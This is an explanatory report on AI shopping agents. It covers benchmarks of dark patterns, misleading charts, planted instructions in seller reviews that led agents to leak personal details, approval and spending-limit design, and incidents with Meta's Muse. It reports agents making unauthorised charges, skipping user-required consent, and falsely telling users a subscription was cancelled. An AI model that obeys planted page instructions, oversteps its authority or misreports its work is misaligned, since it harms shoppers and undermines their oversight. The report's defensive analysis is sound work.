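Agents' responses to false claims of popularity differed widely between two studies. In SusBench, where such a claim might promote a free trial that nobody had asked for, agents avoided them more than 92% of the time. In *DECEPTICON*, agents fell for them in 60% to 94% of runs, compared with 18% for people. One possible reason is that some of the requests in *DECEPTICON* were vague, such as buying "the best" air fryer, so the agent needed a basis for choosing and the store's claim provided one. Badges seemed to work in the same way in the experiments on rankings.

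Obstruction was the most effective trap, catching agents in 86% to 100% of runs and people in 44%. But 55% of the time, people missed costs or products that a store had slipped into an order, slightly more often than the best agent (50%).

### When the total is wrong

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) tested what happens when the store changes the order itself. They gave five models 45 shopping tasks on a replica store, running from finding a product to checkout. Their software added a pop-up or banner, changed where a link led, put an unrequested item in the cart, or raised the total by 20%.

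Each agent did every task with a short warning that websites may not be trustworthy, and again with detailed safety rules. The rules included checking that the cart contained only what the user wanted and that the prices added up. The table shows how often three of the models did something unsafe, first with the warning and then with the rules.

| Deception | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
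|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 53% → 6% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 41% |
| Pop-up tailored to the task | 83% → 6% | 2% → 0% | 100% → 89% |
| Link leading elsewhere | 100% → 84% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Item added to the cart | 100% → 14% | 100% → 11% | 100% → 27% |
| Total 20% too high | 100% → 88% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 90% |

The rules also led GPT-5.1 to complete fewer purchases. When an unwanted item had been added to the cart, it completed 53% of purchases under the short warning and 9% under the rules. However, every order completed under the warning included the unwanted item, so the shopper should not have wanted those purchases. In some runs with the rules, GPT-5.1 removed the item and then finished the purchase, which is probably what most shoppers would prefer.

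The inflated total is more worrying because GPT-5.1 missed it every time, even with an explicit rule. It did better when the researchers raised the total by 50% or 100%. A 20% increase would bring the total for the $389 monitor to about $467, and a model might take the difference for tax and delivery. The harness could check the total without the model, using ordinary code that adds the item prices, shipping and tax, subtracts any discount, and stops if the result differs from the total shown. This works only if the store itemises its charges, and many stores show them only at checkout.

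### Whether stronger models resist better

Ersoy and colleagues found that more capable agents were easier to deceive. They built TrickyArena, a set of four mock sites (a shop, a health portal, a streaming service and a news site) with 14 dark patterns that they can switch on separately. They tested six agents, all using GPT-4o, on 88 combinations of a task and one dark pattern, running each combination three times. On average, the agents fell for the pattern 41% of the time. The table includes five of the six agents.

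| Agent | Tasks completed with no dark pattern | Fell for the pattern | Completed the task and avoided the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserUse | 76% | 69% | 14% |
| DoBrowser | 73% | 46% | 16% |
| Skyvern | 72% | 72% | 16% |
| VisualWebArena | 31% | 31% | 13% |
| WebArena | 31% | 15% | 18% |

The last column matters most to a shopper, and the agents hardly differ on it. Weak agents often avoided a trap by accident. The researchers watched 50 recordings of runs that failed the task but avoided the trap, and in most of them the agent had got stuck at a pop-up or failed before it reached the trap.

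Accidents don't fully explain the difference between the agents, though. Among runs that completed the task, BrowserUse fell for the pattern in 77% and WebArena in 22%. This comparison may still be unfair to BrowserUse, since WebArena may have completed mostly tasks whose traps were easy to avoid.

The researchers tested three agents with and without screenshots. With screenshots, all three completed fewer tasks and two fell for more dark patterns. Agents also did worse when they faced several dark patterns at once. BrowserUse ignored a request for a political donation when that was the only dark pattern, but clicked "donate now" when three pop-ups appeared during the same task.

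Cuvin and colleagues report the same trend within one family of models. The share of runs that fell for a dark pattern rose from 38.5% with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5-VL to 73.7% with the 72-billion-parameter version. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer raised its share from 37.6% to 71.2%. In one run with little reasoning, it classed an urgent pop-up for an air fryer as marketing and closed it. With more reasoning, it also closed the pop-up, but later treated it as a possible clue to a worthwhile product and bought that air fryer. More reasoning made no clear difference to OpenAI's o3.

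The small Qwen model may also appear resistant because it is not very capable. It succeeded in 11.7% of runs and fell for the trap in 38.5%, so in about half of its runs it did neither. It fell for the trap in at least 77% of the runs where it did one or the other. The large model's figures are consistent with a similar rate, so they don't prove that scale itself made it more susceptible.

Shi and colleagues found more mixed results. GPT-5.1 ignored ordinary pop-ups that fooled the older GPT-4o half the time, but was no better at noticing a wrong total. The newer models in *CAVEAT* also resisted truthful steering by rank and placement much better than the older ones. The disagreement seems to depend partly on the kind of trap. Newer models have learned to distrust pop-ups that look like adverts, but they have little reason to suspect a deception that doesn't disrupt the task.

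None of these four dark-pattern studies tested a model newer than GPT-5.1 (November 2025), so they are better evidence of which traps are difficult than of how often current agents fall for them.

### Warnings and a second opinion

A shopper can add a warning about dark patterns to the request. Ersoy and colleagues tested warnings at three levels of detail in two scenarios, and the most detailed ones reduced agents' susceptibility by about 32%, to 43%. Those warnings named the particular dark pattern and explained how to avoid it, but a shopper could rarely write such a specific warning before visiting the store.

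Cuvin and colleagues tested two defences against dark patterns. One was a warning in the agent's prompt, with definitions and examples, and the other was a guardrail, a second model that examines each page and flags the element the agent should avoid. The warning reduced the dark patterns' effectiveness by an average of 12%, and the guardrail by 28.6%. Task success rose from 23.4% with no defence to 42.6% with the warning and 58.3% with the guardrail. The guardrail did worse than the warning on misdirection, where misleading wording or design can be hard to distinguish from the store's normal content.

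Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, trained the second model for this job. Their system, DUDE, shows an evaluator the screenshot, the task and the place where the agent wants to click. The evaluator judges whether the click is useful, useless or deceptive, and gives its confidence γ, between 0 and 1. Only a click it considers useful goes ahead. During training, the evaluator earns γ for a correct judgment and

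−α × ω × γ

for a wrong one. The factor α reduces the penalty in ambiguous cases, such as a click near the edge of a button. The severity ω is 1 if the evaluator rejects a good click and 10 if it approves a deceptive one. With α at 1 and confidence at 0.8, blocking the real checkout button costs 0.8 points, while approving a fake one costs 8. A second stage turns the evaluator's mistakes into written advice that it receives with each later decision.

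Without the severity weighting, the evaluator rated 27.5% of deceptive clicks as useful, compared with 9.8% under the full reward. The loss in task performance depended on which model served as the evaluator. The table gives results for the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 200 tasks.

| Evaluator | Tasks completed | Runs that failed through deception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 23.5% |
| Small model (Qwen3-VL-2B) | 35.5% | 0% |
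| Larger model (UI-TARS-1.5-7B) | 58.0% | 1.5% |

The small evaluator eliminated deception, but the agent completed almost a fifth fewer tasks successfully. The larger one reduced deception and increased task success, largely because it also caught misplaced clicks. Token use rose from about 10,600 to 17,300 per task, although the runs finished sooner because they took fewer steps.

Zhang and colleagues report a 53.8% overall reduction in deception, but individual results vary widely. The written advice alone reduced a closed model's deception rate only from 25.0% to 19.4%. The tasks use static screenshots from a benchmark built around deception, so they are a poor guide to how often the evaluator would block legitimate clicks on an ordinary store. The paper also sets a limit of three steps per task but reports averages of up to 28.67 steps, which makes its savings in steps and time hard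 to interpret.

### When the evidence deceives

An evaluator that checks clicks may not help if the button is accurately labeled but the information that led the agent to it is misleading. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 140 pairs of tasks on mock business dashboards. An agent had to read a chart and then choose an action in a form, such as which region should get priority. The tasks in each pair differed only in the chart, which was clear in one and misleading in the other, though the agent could still work out the right answer from the misleading chart.

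Thirteen models completed an average of 77.4% of tasks with clear charts and 43.2% with misleading ones. In 89% of the cases where a model succeeded with the clear chart but failed with the misleading one, it chose the action that the misleading chart falsely suggested. The misleading charts led agents to a particular mistake, much as the promoted products did in *CAVEAT*.

These models are newer than those in the dark-pattern studies. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 51.4% of the tasks with misleading charts, against 36.4% for GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, 54.3%. A general warning raised the average for six models from 40.8% to 45.6%, still far below their 76.4% with clear charts. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 a written procedure for checking charts, it completed 20 misleading-chart tasks it had previously failed, but failed 17 it had previously completed.

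The benchmark has no shopping tasks, but stores also use charts. Suppose one monitor displays 97% of a standard range of colours and another displays 99%. A bar chart whose axis starts at 96% makes the second bar three times as tall, so an agent might spend another $100 on a difference that hardly anyone would see. The agent could avoid this mistake by comparing the two numbers in the specifications, if the store publishes them.

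### Planted instructions

Much of the text in a store comes from sellers' listings and customers' reviews, and neither the shopper nor the store has much reason to trust the people who wrote it. A planted instruction is text that someone puts on a page to direct an agent. An agent should treat everything on the page as information about the product, never as permission to buy something the shopper didn't ask for or to share the shopper's address.

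Planted instructions are difficult to guard against because the model receives the page in the same stream of text as the shopper's request. Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart, but a language model has to judge from context which text to treat as instructions. The harness can label the page as untrusted, but the model still has to act on the label.

*SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in web agents and found all of them vulnerable to subtle manipulation. Ersoy and colleagues noted that planted instructions, unlike dark patterns, had rarely been documented outside research. But they wrote before Meta and OpenAI released consumer agents that can spend money, which give attackers more reason to plant instructions.

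The developers' published designs use safeguards such as Meta's Sentinel, hidden card numbers and shopper approval to limit what a misled agent can do, so they don't rely on the model to recognise every planted instruction. These safeguards don't stop a false claim in a review from changing which monitor the agent recommends.

### Counterfeit shops

A counterfeit shop is a site that imitates a real store, or poses as one that doesn't exist, to take shoppers' money or personal details. An agent that searches the whole web for the lowest price may be especially likely to find one, because scammers who never intend to deliver can advertise any price.

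The closest experimental evidence comes from the changed link in Shi and colleagues' replica store. The screenshot looked normal, and only the page's underlying structure showed that the link led elsewhere. All five models followed it every time when given the short warning, and four still did when given the detailed rules. The click itself counted as unsafe, so the test can't show whether an agent would have noticed a fake store on arrival. The test also had no human comparison, and most people would probably have clicked too.

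A harness could compare the site's address with a list of known sellers before letting the agent enter personal details. That would block many imitation sites, but also small, honest shops that aren't on the list. A single-use card number, such as the one Link gives Muse, prevents the counterfeiter from charging the card again, but the shopper can still lose the $389 paid for a monitor that never arrives.

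## Approval before purchase and limits on spending

A single-use card limits what a counterfeit shop can take, but stopping a bad order before payment costs less. The approval request is the shopper's last good chance to stop one, whether the agent chose the wrong size or relied on a planted review. It works only if the request shows the detail that is wrong and the shopper reads it.

### What an approval request should show

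| Detail | What it might say for the monitor | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | 5120 × 2880, 32-inch, with the model number | The agent left the size on the default 27 inches |
| Seller | The company that ships it, if not the store itself | A third party with a different warranty |
| Quantity | 1 | A repeated click added a second monitor |
| Full price | $389 plus $32 tax and delivery, $421 in total | The order is over a $400 budget |
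| Recurring charges | None, or a protection plan at a monthly price | The store had already ticked a subscription |
| Delivery | The address and the promised date | An old address in the account |
| Returns | The deadline, and who pays the postage | A sale item that the store won't take back |

Many stores show the full price only at checkout, so the agent usually has to reach it before asking the shopper for approval. If the total changes afterwards, the agent should ask again, because the shopper approved a different price.

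The request should also repeat what the shopper asked for. A shopper who sees "4K monitor, $329" next to "highest resolution under $400" may question a choice that would look fine by itself. But the shopper still can't see that a 5K monitor exists, because the request shows only the cart and not the products the agent passed over. Shoppers reviewing a purchase are therefore much more likely to catch a wrong size than a missed alternative. The agent could make missed alternatives easier to catch by adding how many monitors it compared and which came second.

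### What Muse and Dots ask for

Muse and Dots both ask for approval before every purchase, but Dots seem to show the shopper more detail. A Dot's user sees the items, the total and the card. Stripe's description of Muse's Link wallet mentions only the total, which the shopper approves in the chat. A shopper who saw only the total could not tell that the agent had chosen the wrong size, though the agent may have given the other details earlier in the conversation. Neither description mentions the seller or the return terms.

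The Face ID or fingerprint check for Dots stops someone who picks up an unlocked phone from approving an order. It is good evidence that the account's owner approved the order but weak evidence that they read it, since a glance at the phone is enough to pass.

Both wallets enforce approval outside the model. Constantin reports that the payment network issues a Dot's payment token only after the user approves, so a Dot that skips the approval step can't pay with the wallet. The same should hold for the virtual cards that Link issues to Muse, because each one covers only an approved purchase.

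But neither wallet can stop an agent that presses "buy now" in a store account with a saved card. That takes another safeguard, such as Meta's Sentinel, which checks what Muse sends to the internet. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), Dots have a separate check before they act, and users can set rules on what a Dot may do alone. Meta also gives users a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do, which could help a shopper notice an order they never approved.

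The *Operator System Card* warns that Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent, could make mistakes that are hard to reverse, and lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards.

### When an order is worth an interruption

Approving every order is simple, but it costs the shopper some attention each time. Let *p* be the chance that the order is wrong, *q* the chance that the shopper would notice, *L* the loss from a wrong order and *c* the cost of the interruption. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the shopper pays *c* every time and still suffers the errors they miss, for a total of *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Asking is cheaper when

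*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

This resembles the earlier rule for questions about preferences, but adds *q* because a shopper who approves an order may overlook a mistake in it. The earlier rule didn't need this term because a shopper who answers a question, such as one about USB-C ports, supplies a fact.

Suppose a monitor order has a 5% chance of being wrong, the shopper would notice half of the errors if asked to approve the order, a wrong monitor costs $30 in postage and trouble, and an interruption costs 50 cents. Asking prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × $30 = $0.75, which is more than $0.50, so the agent should ask. For a $4 carton of milk that the shopper would throw away if it were wrong, asking prevents an average loss of only $0.10 at the same chances, so the agent should buy it without asking.

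Shoppers usually buy many groceries at once, though. With 30 such items, one approval request for the whole basket could prevent $3.00 of losses, which might justify the $1.50 cost of reading a longer list. If the list is so long that the shopper notices only 20% of the errors, the benefit falls to $1.20 and the request is no longer worthwhile. Listing only the changes from last week's order would take less time to read and probably help the shopper catch more mistakes.

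The rule covers only the mistakes that approval prevents. Approval also gives the wallet and the store a record that the shopper agreed to pay. While agents are new, that record may be reason enough to ask the shopper to approve even a routine purchase such as milk.

### Where the rule fails

An agent estimates *p* poorly. If it mistakes a crossed-out price for the current one, it has no particular reason to doubt the order, so it will underestimate the risk in the cases where asking would help. In the monitor example, an agent that put the chance of error at 2% would calculate a benefit of $0.30 and not ask. Developers could instead estimate *p* from past orders, using data such as the share of monitors that shoppers returned as wrong, but a new store or an unusual product would have no such history.

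The value of *q* falls as people get used to approving. If 95% of orders are right, a shopper who approves every order without reading it is right 95% of the time. According to Axios, Meta's executives said at the launch of Muse that asking about every small action can lead people to approve by reflex. Muse therefore lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them.

A needless request therefore takes up the shopper's time and also makes later requests less useful. If frequent requests about milk lower the shopper's chance of noticing a wrong monitor from 50% to 30%, the benefit of asking about the monitor falls from $0.75 to $0.45, which is less than the cost of the interruption. With these numbers, asking stops being worthwhile once *q* falls below one third. To get the shopper to read the important requests, an agent has to leave out most of the others, or at least make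 them look different.

Some losses also don't fit into *L*. A refund can't make up for a birthday present that arrives a day late or a Social Security number that the agent typed into a form. For personal details and purchases that affect someone's health, a fixed rule that the agent must always ask the shopper first is probably better.

### How often models ask when they should

In *SovereignPA-Bench*, Liu (2026) tested whether 17 open-weight models followed fixed rules on a simulated booking and shopping platform with text pages. Tasks ranged from reserving a table to ordering a laptop. The agent had to buy the cheapest of six options that met the user's requirements, stay within a budget and add no extras. It needed the user's consent for two named personal details and, in 21% of the test situations, for any charge above a set amount.

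A run succeeded only if the agent placed the right order, shared only what the service needed, got every required consent and approval, and reported truthfully. Liu counted unnecessary questions separately so that a high success rate couldn't hide excessive questioning. Simple programs written for the test served as a comparison.

| Agent | Runs that succeeded | Required questions asked | Unnecessary questions per run | Runs with an unauthorised charge |
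|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 82% | 82% | 0.03 | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 70% | 0.17 | 1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 33% | 66% | 2.44 | 6% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 30% | 42% | 0.29 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 12% | 23% | 2.84 | 11% |
| Program that never asks | 51% | 0% | 0 | 18% |
| Program that always asks | 100% | 100% | 2.12 | 0% |
| Program that asks only when required | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0% |

Granite went over the budget or skipped an approval about as often as the program that never asks. That program succeeded more often than 15 of the 17 models, mainly because it picked the right option much more often. The programs' scores show that the tasks were solvable, but their rules would be of little use on Amazon, where the pages don't follow a fixed format.

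Models that asked more unnecessary questions generally succeeded less often (correlation −0.67), partly because the smallest models got stuck in loops. About two thirds of Qwen3.5-2B's unnecessary questions repeated one it had already asked.

The most common breach was submitting a personal detail without the required consent, which agents did in 22% of ordinary runs. The service nearly always needed the detail, so the agents weren't leaking it to the wrong party, but they had skipped a step the user had explicitly demanded.

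When the platform added two "recommended" fields that the service didn't need, the share of runs in which agents sent unnecessary details rose from 2.4% to 58%. When reviews contained planted instructions, agents sent the provider at least one requested detail in 41% of attempts, compared with 0.7% without the instructions. Sponsored placement raised purchases of the promoted product only from 11% to 12%. It did far more damage in *CAVEAT*, but agents there had to search a whole store, while here all six options and their prices were on one page.

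Liu also raised the scores of two of the models by nine and five points by giving them the list of checks that decided success. A filter that removed promotions, reviews and optional fields raised the scores by five and four points, but it couldn't fix the missing consents because the consent rules came from the user, not the page. Ordinary code in the harness could probably do better by holding back a protected detail until the user agrees, much as the wallets do with payment.

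These figures come from open-weight models that ran with little or no reasoning, so they probably understate what Muse and Dots can do. But the simulated user was easier to deal with than a real one. It always noticed every problem with an order and never tired of questions, which amounts to setting *q* at 100%. The program that always asks would score below 100% with people who approve by habit.

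### When the shopper changes their mind or wants to cancel

An approval can also go out of date if the user's requirements change. In one version of Liu's test, the user added a requirement after the agent's first action. In 54% of runs, agents bought the option that met both the old and new requirements, and their overall success was ten points higher than in runs without a change.

This does not show that agents handle changes well, because the new requirement ruled out every option but one, which made the right choice easier. When the user sent a similar message that only repeated the old requirement, success rose by two points, which could be chance. A shopper who adds "it has to have USB-C" narrows the search in the same way. Liu did not test changes that widen the search, such as raising the budget from $400 to $500, after which the agent would have to return to monitors it had already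 ruled out.

When the user left a decision open and told the agent to ask about it before booking, agents asked in only 46% of runs. Even Gemma-4-31B, the best model overall, asked in 42%.

The test also included subscriptions that the platform made hard to cancel, with offers to stay at a discount or pause the plan. When users added a sentence ruling out such offers in advance, no agent accepted one in 1,343 runs. When users only asked to cancel, agents accepted an offer in 168 of 1,343 runs, and four models accounted for all of these.

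False reports of success are harder to prevent. In 184 of the 440 runs where the agent failed to get past the obstruction and cancel, it told the user that it had succeeded. More than half of these false reports came from one very small model. A shopper who believes such a report keeps paying every month, so the agent should show the store's own confirmation that the subscription has ended.

### What a signed mandate proves

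If an agent's report can be false, the shopper and the store need a better record of what the shopper allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides this record through mandates, which it protects with cryptographic signatures. Software signs an order by combining the order's text with a secret key to produce a code that anyone can check but only the key's holder can make. If someone later changes the price from $389 to $429, the check fails.

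AP2 has an Intent Mandate, which records what the shopper wants, and a Cart Mandate, which covers one particular order, as de Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe. For the monitor, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The shopper asks for one monitor for at most $400, including tax and delivery. The agent's software turns this into an Intent Mandate, which the shopper signs.
2. The agent searches and chooses a monitor. The store prepares a checkout with the exact item, price and terms, and signs it.
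3. The shopper reviews the order and signs the Cart Mandate. If the shopper isn't there to do this, the Intent Mandate has to provide the authority for the purchase.
4. The payment goes through, and the shopper gets a receipt.
5. If someone disputes the order later, the parties compare the mandates with the receipt.

In their four detailed assessments, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that the agent's own notes were the only record of the terms on display. The store's signature would fill this gap, but only at stores that adopt the protocol.

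| Question | Can the signatures answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the shopper authorise this cart? | Yes, as long as nobody else can use the shopper's key |
| Did the store offer these terms? | Yes, if the store signed them |
| Has anyone changed the order since? | Yes |
| Is the total within the limit? | Software can check, if the mandate states whether the limit includes tax and delivery |
| Is this the highest-resolution monitor under $400? | No, because that depends on monitors that aren't in the cart |
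| Did the shopper read the order before signing? | No |

Suppose the agent never finds the 5K monitor, puts the 4K one in the cart, and the shopper approves it. Every signature is valid, but the signatures prove only that the shopper authorised the cart, not that it fits the request. *CAVEAT*'s verification tool comes closer to checking the fit, because it requires evidence that the agent searched the catalogue. A mandate can make a hard requirement such as the price limit easy to enforce, but whether an item meets a comparative preference depends on what else the store sells.

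The software that writes the Intent Mandate can also make a mistake. If it wrongly records "a 4K monitor under $400", the agent may follow the mandate and buy the wrong product. The shopper should read the mandate as well as the cart. A mandate may also need to expire or be easy to withdraw, since its signature still passes the check after the shopper has changed their mind.

The card networks are building related systems. Forkast names Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and American Express's ACE as rivals to become the standard. Some of this work records what the shopper authorised, and some lets a store identify the agent that placed an order, though that doesn't show that the agent chose well.

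### Limits on spending

A spending limit enforced by the wallet or card network works even when the agent misreads the page. A limit in the model's instructions is much weaker, as the unauthorised charges in *SovereignPA-Bench* show.

Payment companies already restrict what an agent can buy with its credentials. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025, its payment tokens worked only for specific merchants and amounts, according to VentureBeat. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Visa's payment feature for ChatGPT would have spending limits, required approval steps and approved merchants. These restrictions also help against planted instructions, because an agent fooled by a fake review still can't spend $2,000 when its limit is $400 or pay an unapproved merchant.

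A spending limit reduces how much a shopper can lose on a wrong purchase, but it doesn't help the agent choose the right product. An agent with a $400 limit can still buy the wrong $329 monitor. A limit on each purchase also doesn't cap the total, so an agent that may spend $50 at a time could make 20 purchases and spend $1,000. Shoppers would usually also need a monthly limit and a separate rule for subscriptions, whose first payment may be small or zero.

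According to Steele, OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, and users could set spending limits, time periods and categories. The rule for asking gives a rough idea of where to set a spending limit. If the agent has a 5% chance of making an error, the shopper has a 50% chance of noticing it, and the interruption is valued at 50 cents, asking for approval is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than $20.

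Whether an agent should ask for approval depends on how much a mistaken purchase would cost the shopper, which can differ from the product's price. Buying the wrong $389 monitor may cost only $30 in trouble if returns are free, while buying the wrong non-refundable $60 ticket costs the full $60. A price limit between those two amounts would let the agent buy the ticket without asking but make it ask about the monitor, even though a mistake with the ticket would cost more. A better rule would combine the price with the return terms, but the agent would then have to read those terms correctly, and stores don't always publish them clearly.

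### How much control shoppers want

Surveys suggest that most people want to keep some control over purchases made by AI, although companies with something to sell paid for much of the evidence. The email marketing company Omnisend commissioned a survey in January 2026 that included 1,072 US shoppers. Practical Ecommerce's *Shoppers Want AI Help, Not Control* reports that 8% were fully comfortable with AI completing purchases and 20% were not comfortable at all. Nearly three quarters wanted some kind of restriction on transactions, a preference that approvals and spending limits could meet.

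Visa (2026) paid the Harris Poll to survey 2,065 US consumers in May. Only 23% trusted generative AI to handle payments for them, but 61% would trust Visa to handle purchases by agents. Visa uses the difference to argue that shoppers want a payment brand they know. The 61% figure is harder to accept than the 23% figure, since Visa chose the questions and benefits from the answer.

In a February survey of 1,500 US adults by the research firm Ipsos, 27% of Generation Z said they would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval, compared with 4% of Generation X and younger baby boomers. People were more willing to let an agent buy familiar brands or work from a list they had written, according to Practical Ecommerce. These preferences roughly match the rule for when an agent should ask for approval, because a repeat order is less likely to be wrong.

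All three surveys came before Muse and Dots, so most respondents were probably imagining an agent rather than describing one they had used. In the Omnisend survey, 56% also said they always or usually double-check AI recommendations before buying. They may well check when they ask a chatbot about a monitor once a year, but stop checking when an agent sends them three orders a week to approve.

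## Wrong orders: who is harmed and who pays

A shopper who stops reading approval requests will eventually approve a wrong order. If the item is a monitor, the shopper may lose $30 and an hour returning it, and the store gets back an opened box. Other mistakes harm people who never used an agent, or cause damage that a refund can't undo.

| Harm | Who bears it | Can money repair it? |
|---|---|---|
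| Unwanted goods, postage and lost time | The shopper | Mostly |
| Disclosure of an address or other personal details | The user, and sometimes a stranger who acts on them | No |
| Returns and disputed charges | The store | Partly, since an opened monitor sells for less and returned eggs don't sell at all |
| Goods stuck in someone's cart | Other customers, and the store that could have sold to them | Rarely, because those customers seldom find out |

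### Seventy-two eggs

Matt Smith, of the investment firm Rebellionaire, gave an AI agent a photo of his grocery list and ended up with 72 eggs, in four cartons of 18 that the agent had put in his cart, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why*. When Smith asked why, the agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. Smith pointed out that eggs weren't on his list, and the agent replied that it had added them for no reason.

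Neither explanation is very reliable, because the agent had no record of why it chose four cartons and was guessing. Smith attributes the eggs to a hallucination, meaning that the model made the item up. He may well be right, but the eggs could also have come from an earlier order or a suggestion on the page. Only a log of each action, with the page the model received at the time, could show where they came from.

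Smith had also checked out the cart himself, so he had a chance to notice the four cartons of eggs the agent had chosen, but he didn't. The story is based on Smith's account and his screenshot, and Landymore doesn't name the agent or the store.

### Muse and the seller's address

*Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard in late September 2026. Muse accepted a low offer and gave the buyer the address of Robb's building. The buyer arrived at about 9:15 pm, and at 9:27 Muse messaged him "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

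David Singleton of the Muse team first responded that in similar cases Meta had investigated, Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already there.

The cause was a permission that was broader than Robb realised. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that he had given Muse the address as a pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages. That permission also covered a reply template containing the address. Singleton reported that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". The controls may have worked as Meta built them, but Robb thought he had allowed Muse to answer questions and expected it to ask again before inviting someone to his building. According to Robb, Meta intends to make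 the prompt clearer.

A shopper could make the same mistake Robb made as a seller. An agent with standing permission to message sellers might send the shopper's address to every seller it asks about a monitor. A better permission would let the agent answer routine questions but make it stop before giving out an address, agreeing on a price or arranging a meeting.

Robb could take down the listing, but the buyer would still know where he lives. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto makes a similar point about agents in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026). An agent with access to a credit card account can read the whole transaction history within seconds, and if the user later withdraws access, there is "no taking back" what the agent has already read.

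### Ten items on hold at The RealReal

The RealReal sells second-hand luxury goods, most of them one of a kind, so it reserves an item for 20 minutes when a customer puts it in a cart. Mia Sato, a reporter for The Verge, had Meta's AI agent, Muse, put a brand's ten newest listings in her cart and add them again each time the holds expired. Other customers could not buy the items for much of the day, and Sato bought none of them, according to Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026).

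The accounts differ on how much work this took. Radar Digital describes a single standing instruction, while EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026) reports that Sato repeated her request after each hold expired. If she did, she could have done nearly the same by hand. A standing instruction could block ten items for as long as the agent kept running. Doing that by hand for eight hours would take 24 rounds and 240 additions to the cart, which few people would have the patience for.

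Muse did what Sato asked, so it didn't malfunction. Its approval step protects the user's money, and a hold costs the user nothing. Any harm falls on other customers, although the test doesn't prove that any of them missed a purchase.

The RealReal's chief technology officer told The Verge that the company would keep letting outside agents browse and use accounts. A few days later, the company was planning to make it harder for them to log in, fill carts and check out (Yildirim, 2026, *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents*). Limiting how often one account can renew a hold would have been a narrower remedy. It would still let agents buy things, and it would also stop people who repeatedly renew holds by hand.

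### How common such mistakes are

Nobody can work out an error rate from these stories, because a handful of them could appear whether one order in 100,000 went badly wrong or one in 100. Yildirim cites Meta's figure of more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada who had set up Muse agents by late October. If a tenth of them placed one order a month, there would be about a million orders, of which 10 would go badly wrong at the lower rate and 10,000 at the higher.

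The stories that spread are also unrepresentative. People share mistakes that are funny or frightening, and they can't report mistakes they don't notice, such as getting a 4K monitor when a 5K one was available. Sato's test was deliberate, so it shows what Muse can be told to do but not how often that happens. Singleton's mention of similar reports suggests that Robb was not the first to complain, but Singleton didn't say how many there were.

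Return rates would be better evidence, though they would miss errors that shoppers never notice. A store could compare how often people return monitors that agents bought with how often they return the same monitors when they chose them themselves. Many stores can't yet tell which orders came from agents. EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, may work next on a marker for agent transactions, according to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026).

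### Getting the money back for one wrong monitor

Suppose a shopper asks for the highest-resolution monitor under $400 and the agent orders a 4K one for $329. On the day it arrives, the shopper discovers a 5K monitor for $389.

| Route | What the shopper has to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The store's return policy | That the deadline hasn't passed and the monitor is in good condition | A refund, perhaps less postage or a restocking fee |
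| The EU right of withdrawal | Only that the notice is in time | A refund of the price and standard delivery |
| A card dispute | That the payment was unauthorized, or that the store didn't deliver what it agreed to | Probably no refund, since the store sent what the agent ordered |
| Cover from the card or wallet | Whatever the provider's terms require | Depends on the provider |
| A claim against the agent's maker | That the maker broke a promise or was careless | Uncertain, and rarely worth the effort for one monitor |

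The store's return policy is usually the best place to start, because the shopper doesn't have to explain whose mistake it was. But US law gives online shoppers no general right to return something they simply don't want, so a store can refuse to take back a sale item.

In the EU, the Consumer Rights Directive lets consumers who buy online from a business withdraw from the contract within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The store must refund the price and the standard delivery charge. The shopper usually pays the return postage, and may get a smaller refund after using the product more than necessary to check it. The right doesn't depend on who chose the product, so it also applies when an agent made the mistake. It would not have covered Smith's eggs, because the directive excludes goods that spoil quickly, as well as hotel bookings for particular dates.

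A card dispute is poorly suited to an order in which the agent chose the wrong monitor, because the store delivered exactly what was ordered. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Goodwin, explains that credit card customers can dispute goods that they did not accept or that the store did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin expects some shoppers to dispute such purchases anyway, by presenting their dislike of the agent's choice as a delivery problem. If a dispute succeeds, the store normally bears the loss, and a store with too many disputes can face penalties or lose its card processing.

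Some companies now offer their own protection. Purchases that Muse makes through Stripe's Link wallet come with free returns and free protection against loss, damage and price drops, according to PPC Land (2026). Free returns would remove much of the cost of ordering the wrong monitor. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reports that American Express is the only credit card provider with protection against incorrect purchases by AI. According to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026), American Express is also developing a framework to check what the customer intended before an agent pays.

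### A claim against the agent's maker

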